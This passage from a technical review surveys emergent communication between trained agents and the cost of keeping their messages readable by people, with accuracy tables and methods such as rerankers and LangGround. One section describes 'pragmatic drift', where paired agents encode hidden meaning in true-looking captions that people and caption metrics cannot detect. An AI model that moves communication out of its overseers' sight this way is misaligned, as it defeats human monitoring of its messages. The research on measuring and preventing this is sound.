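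| Sender | Accuracy with its trained receiver | Accuracy with people | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | 50% | – |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Captions and task reward together | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reranker, chosen for the task only | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

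Fluency is the log probability of the message under a language model of English, so values closer to zero mean more fluent messages. The figures for people are based on 400 answers per sender.

The invented code worked best for the receiver that trained with it but was useless to people. Training on captions and reward together scored 11 points higher than the noisy-channel reranker with agents but 15 points lower with people. A sender's accuracy with its own receiver is therefore a poor basis for choosing one for human users.

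The rerankers could choose only from what an imperfect caption writer produced, which limited them more than English itself did. When a person saw both scenes and chose from the real captions for the scene being described, human listeners were right 97% of the time, although over only 50 rounds.

Fluent and truthful messages can also fail. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a sender that could send only real captions of the target scene, and let the reward change more and more of the two agents' networks:

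| Parts changed by the reward | Trained receiver | People |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the sender's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Also the receiver's vision | 96% | 88% |

In one case, the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess which scene it meant, but the receiver chose correctly. The two agents must have attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow. The researchers call this pragmatic drift and distinguish it from the loss of grammar or word meaning. Scores that compare messages with captions can't detect it, because the messages are themselves captions.

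Pragmatic drift also arises because the sender and receiver adapt to each other, so one remedy is a receiver that doesn't adapt. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four senders with a fixed receiver already trained on real captions. Accuracy with human receivers rose for three senders, by 6, 5 and 1 points, and fell by 3 points for the sender trained on captions and reward together.

People can also learn the agents' code. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that agents' human partners learned symbols based on prototypes, which are related by their positions in a continuous space, faster and better than symbols that were not related in this way. The prototype-based symbols are still not readable in the sense used here, because people had to learn them.

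### Agents that act in an environment

In the games above, the agents' only task is to send and interpret messages. Agents that also move around and act on partial information have more to learn, and they often get little feedback on their messages. Several studies of such agents report that readable messages do not reduce task performance, or even improve it.

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, start from a trade-off between performance and readability. Agents trained by reward perform well but communicate in vectors that people can't read. Agents based on large language models write readable messages but perform less well because they make things up about their surroundings.

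The method, LangGround, has language-model agents play the team task first and records what they say in each situation. It then trains ordinary agents on the team's reward plus a second loss:

language loss = sum over agents and time steps of [1 − cos(c, h)]

Here c is the vector that the agent sends, and h is a vector representing the sentence that a language-model agent wrote after the same observation and action. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If the records contain no matching situation, h is zero and the agent gets no guidance. A person reads a message by looking up the recorded sentence whose vector is closest to c.

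Li and colleagues report that this maintains task performance, speeds up the emergence of communication, and lets agents work with teammates they haven't trained with. But the agents send continuous vectors, not sentences. The loss ignores a vector's length and allows small differences in direction, so two messages can have the same translation but different effects on the receiver. That could be one reason performance doesn't suffer. A stricter test would translate each vector, convert the translation back into a vector, send that instead, and measure how much reward the team loses.

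*Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* makes the competing pressures explicit. In this 2022 paper, Tucker, Levy and colleagues train agents to maximise

λ_U × utility − λ_I × information lost − λ_C × complexity

Utility is the task reward. Information loss is how badly a separate decoder reconstructs the sender's input from the message, whether or not the task requires that reconstruction. Complexity is the mutual information between inputs and messages, roughly the number of bits the sender uses. Agents trained only to increase utility may develop a code too specific to their task. Those trained only to reduce information loss describe everything in more detail than people would, and those trained only to reduce complexity communicate nothing.

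The tasks were guiding another agent to a place on a map and identifying one of 330 colours. Giving each colour its own name takes log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits, while a vocabulary of 11 equally common colour words carries about 3.5 bits. Human colour names therefore give up some precision for a smaller vocabulary, and the agents could match human naming systems when the researchers gradually changed the weights.

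Tucker and colleagues report that pressure for informativeness generally made agents learn faster and earn more reward, both in their own system and in older designs. But informative messages can still be unreadable to people, since a code can convey everything about a colour in symbols that no person knows. The pressure may help because the decoder gives the sender detailed feedback on every message, while the task reward only reflects whether the team did well.

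Tucker et al. (2022) translated between English and the agents' code in a related workshop paper, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*. Simulated English speakers worked better with trained listeners as the code became more complex, but only until it was about as complex as English, presumably because the English messages contained no further detail to translate.

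Sometimes agents only need to understand people. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a network trained on messages written by a language model compresses sentences into short vectors, and agents learn to act on those vectors. The aim is for agents to understand human teammates without slowing down decisions.

### When readable messages cost accuracy

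The next table shows how much each constraint lowered the task score in the studies that give both scores. As before, a negative value means the score rose.

| Constraint | Receiver | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen English agent (Lu and colleagues) | Agent | 5.1 BLEU |
| Frozen English agent (Lee and colleagues) | Agent | 2.1 BLEU |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 (Lu and colleagues) | Agent | 2.5 BLEU |
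| Noisy-channel reranker instead of an invented code (Lazaridou and colleagues) | Agent | 15 points |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 (Lu and colleagues) | Agent | −0.2 BLEU |
| Seeded iterated learning (Lu and colleagues) | Agent | −1.2 BLEU |
| Language model and grounding (Lee and colleagues) | Agent | −3.6 BLEU |
| Noisy-channel reranker instead of an invented code (Lazaridou and colleagues) | Person | −36 points |

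Requiring human-readable messages lowers accuracy when it leaves the sender little room to adapt. A frozen sender can't learn the vocabulary of image captions, and a reranker can only send captions that its caption generator produced. The loss also tends to be large when the alternative is a code tailored to one receiver.

Making messages human-readable reduces accuracy little or not at all when ordinary words already express the distinctions the task needs and the constraint is loose enough for the sender to learn new uses for those words. The 2016 labelling experiment and supervised self-play with α = 1 are examples.

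The explanation for the gains is less certain, because in most of these cases the constrained agents received something extra, such as captions, images, recorded messages from a language model or a decoder's feedback. Seeded iterated learning is the exception. It uses only messages that the agents write themselves, so its gain is the best evidence that preserving a human language can itself help agents learn a task.

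Differences in tuning also make the gains uncertain. Lee and colleagues tuned all their systems, but the constrained ones had additional weights to adjust. Their agents that were trained on task reward alone scored 2.4 BLEU lower than those of Lu and colleagues, who limited message length in the same way but used Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE. A better-trained baseline might therefore eliminate most of the 3.6-point gain from the two constraints.

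In their small game, Lu and colleagues chose the learning rate and the amount of randomness separately for each method, which is fair to the baselines. For the translation game, they give two different values for the amount of randomness, so it isn't clear that every method had equally good settings. Lazaridou and colleagues compared senders with very different channels. The invented code used up to 10 symbols from a vocabulary of 100, while the captions used up to 25 words from a vocabulary of 2,685, which makes good messages much harder to find by trial and error. Some of the 15-point loss in accuracy may come from this larger search rather than from having to write English.
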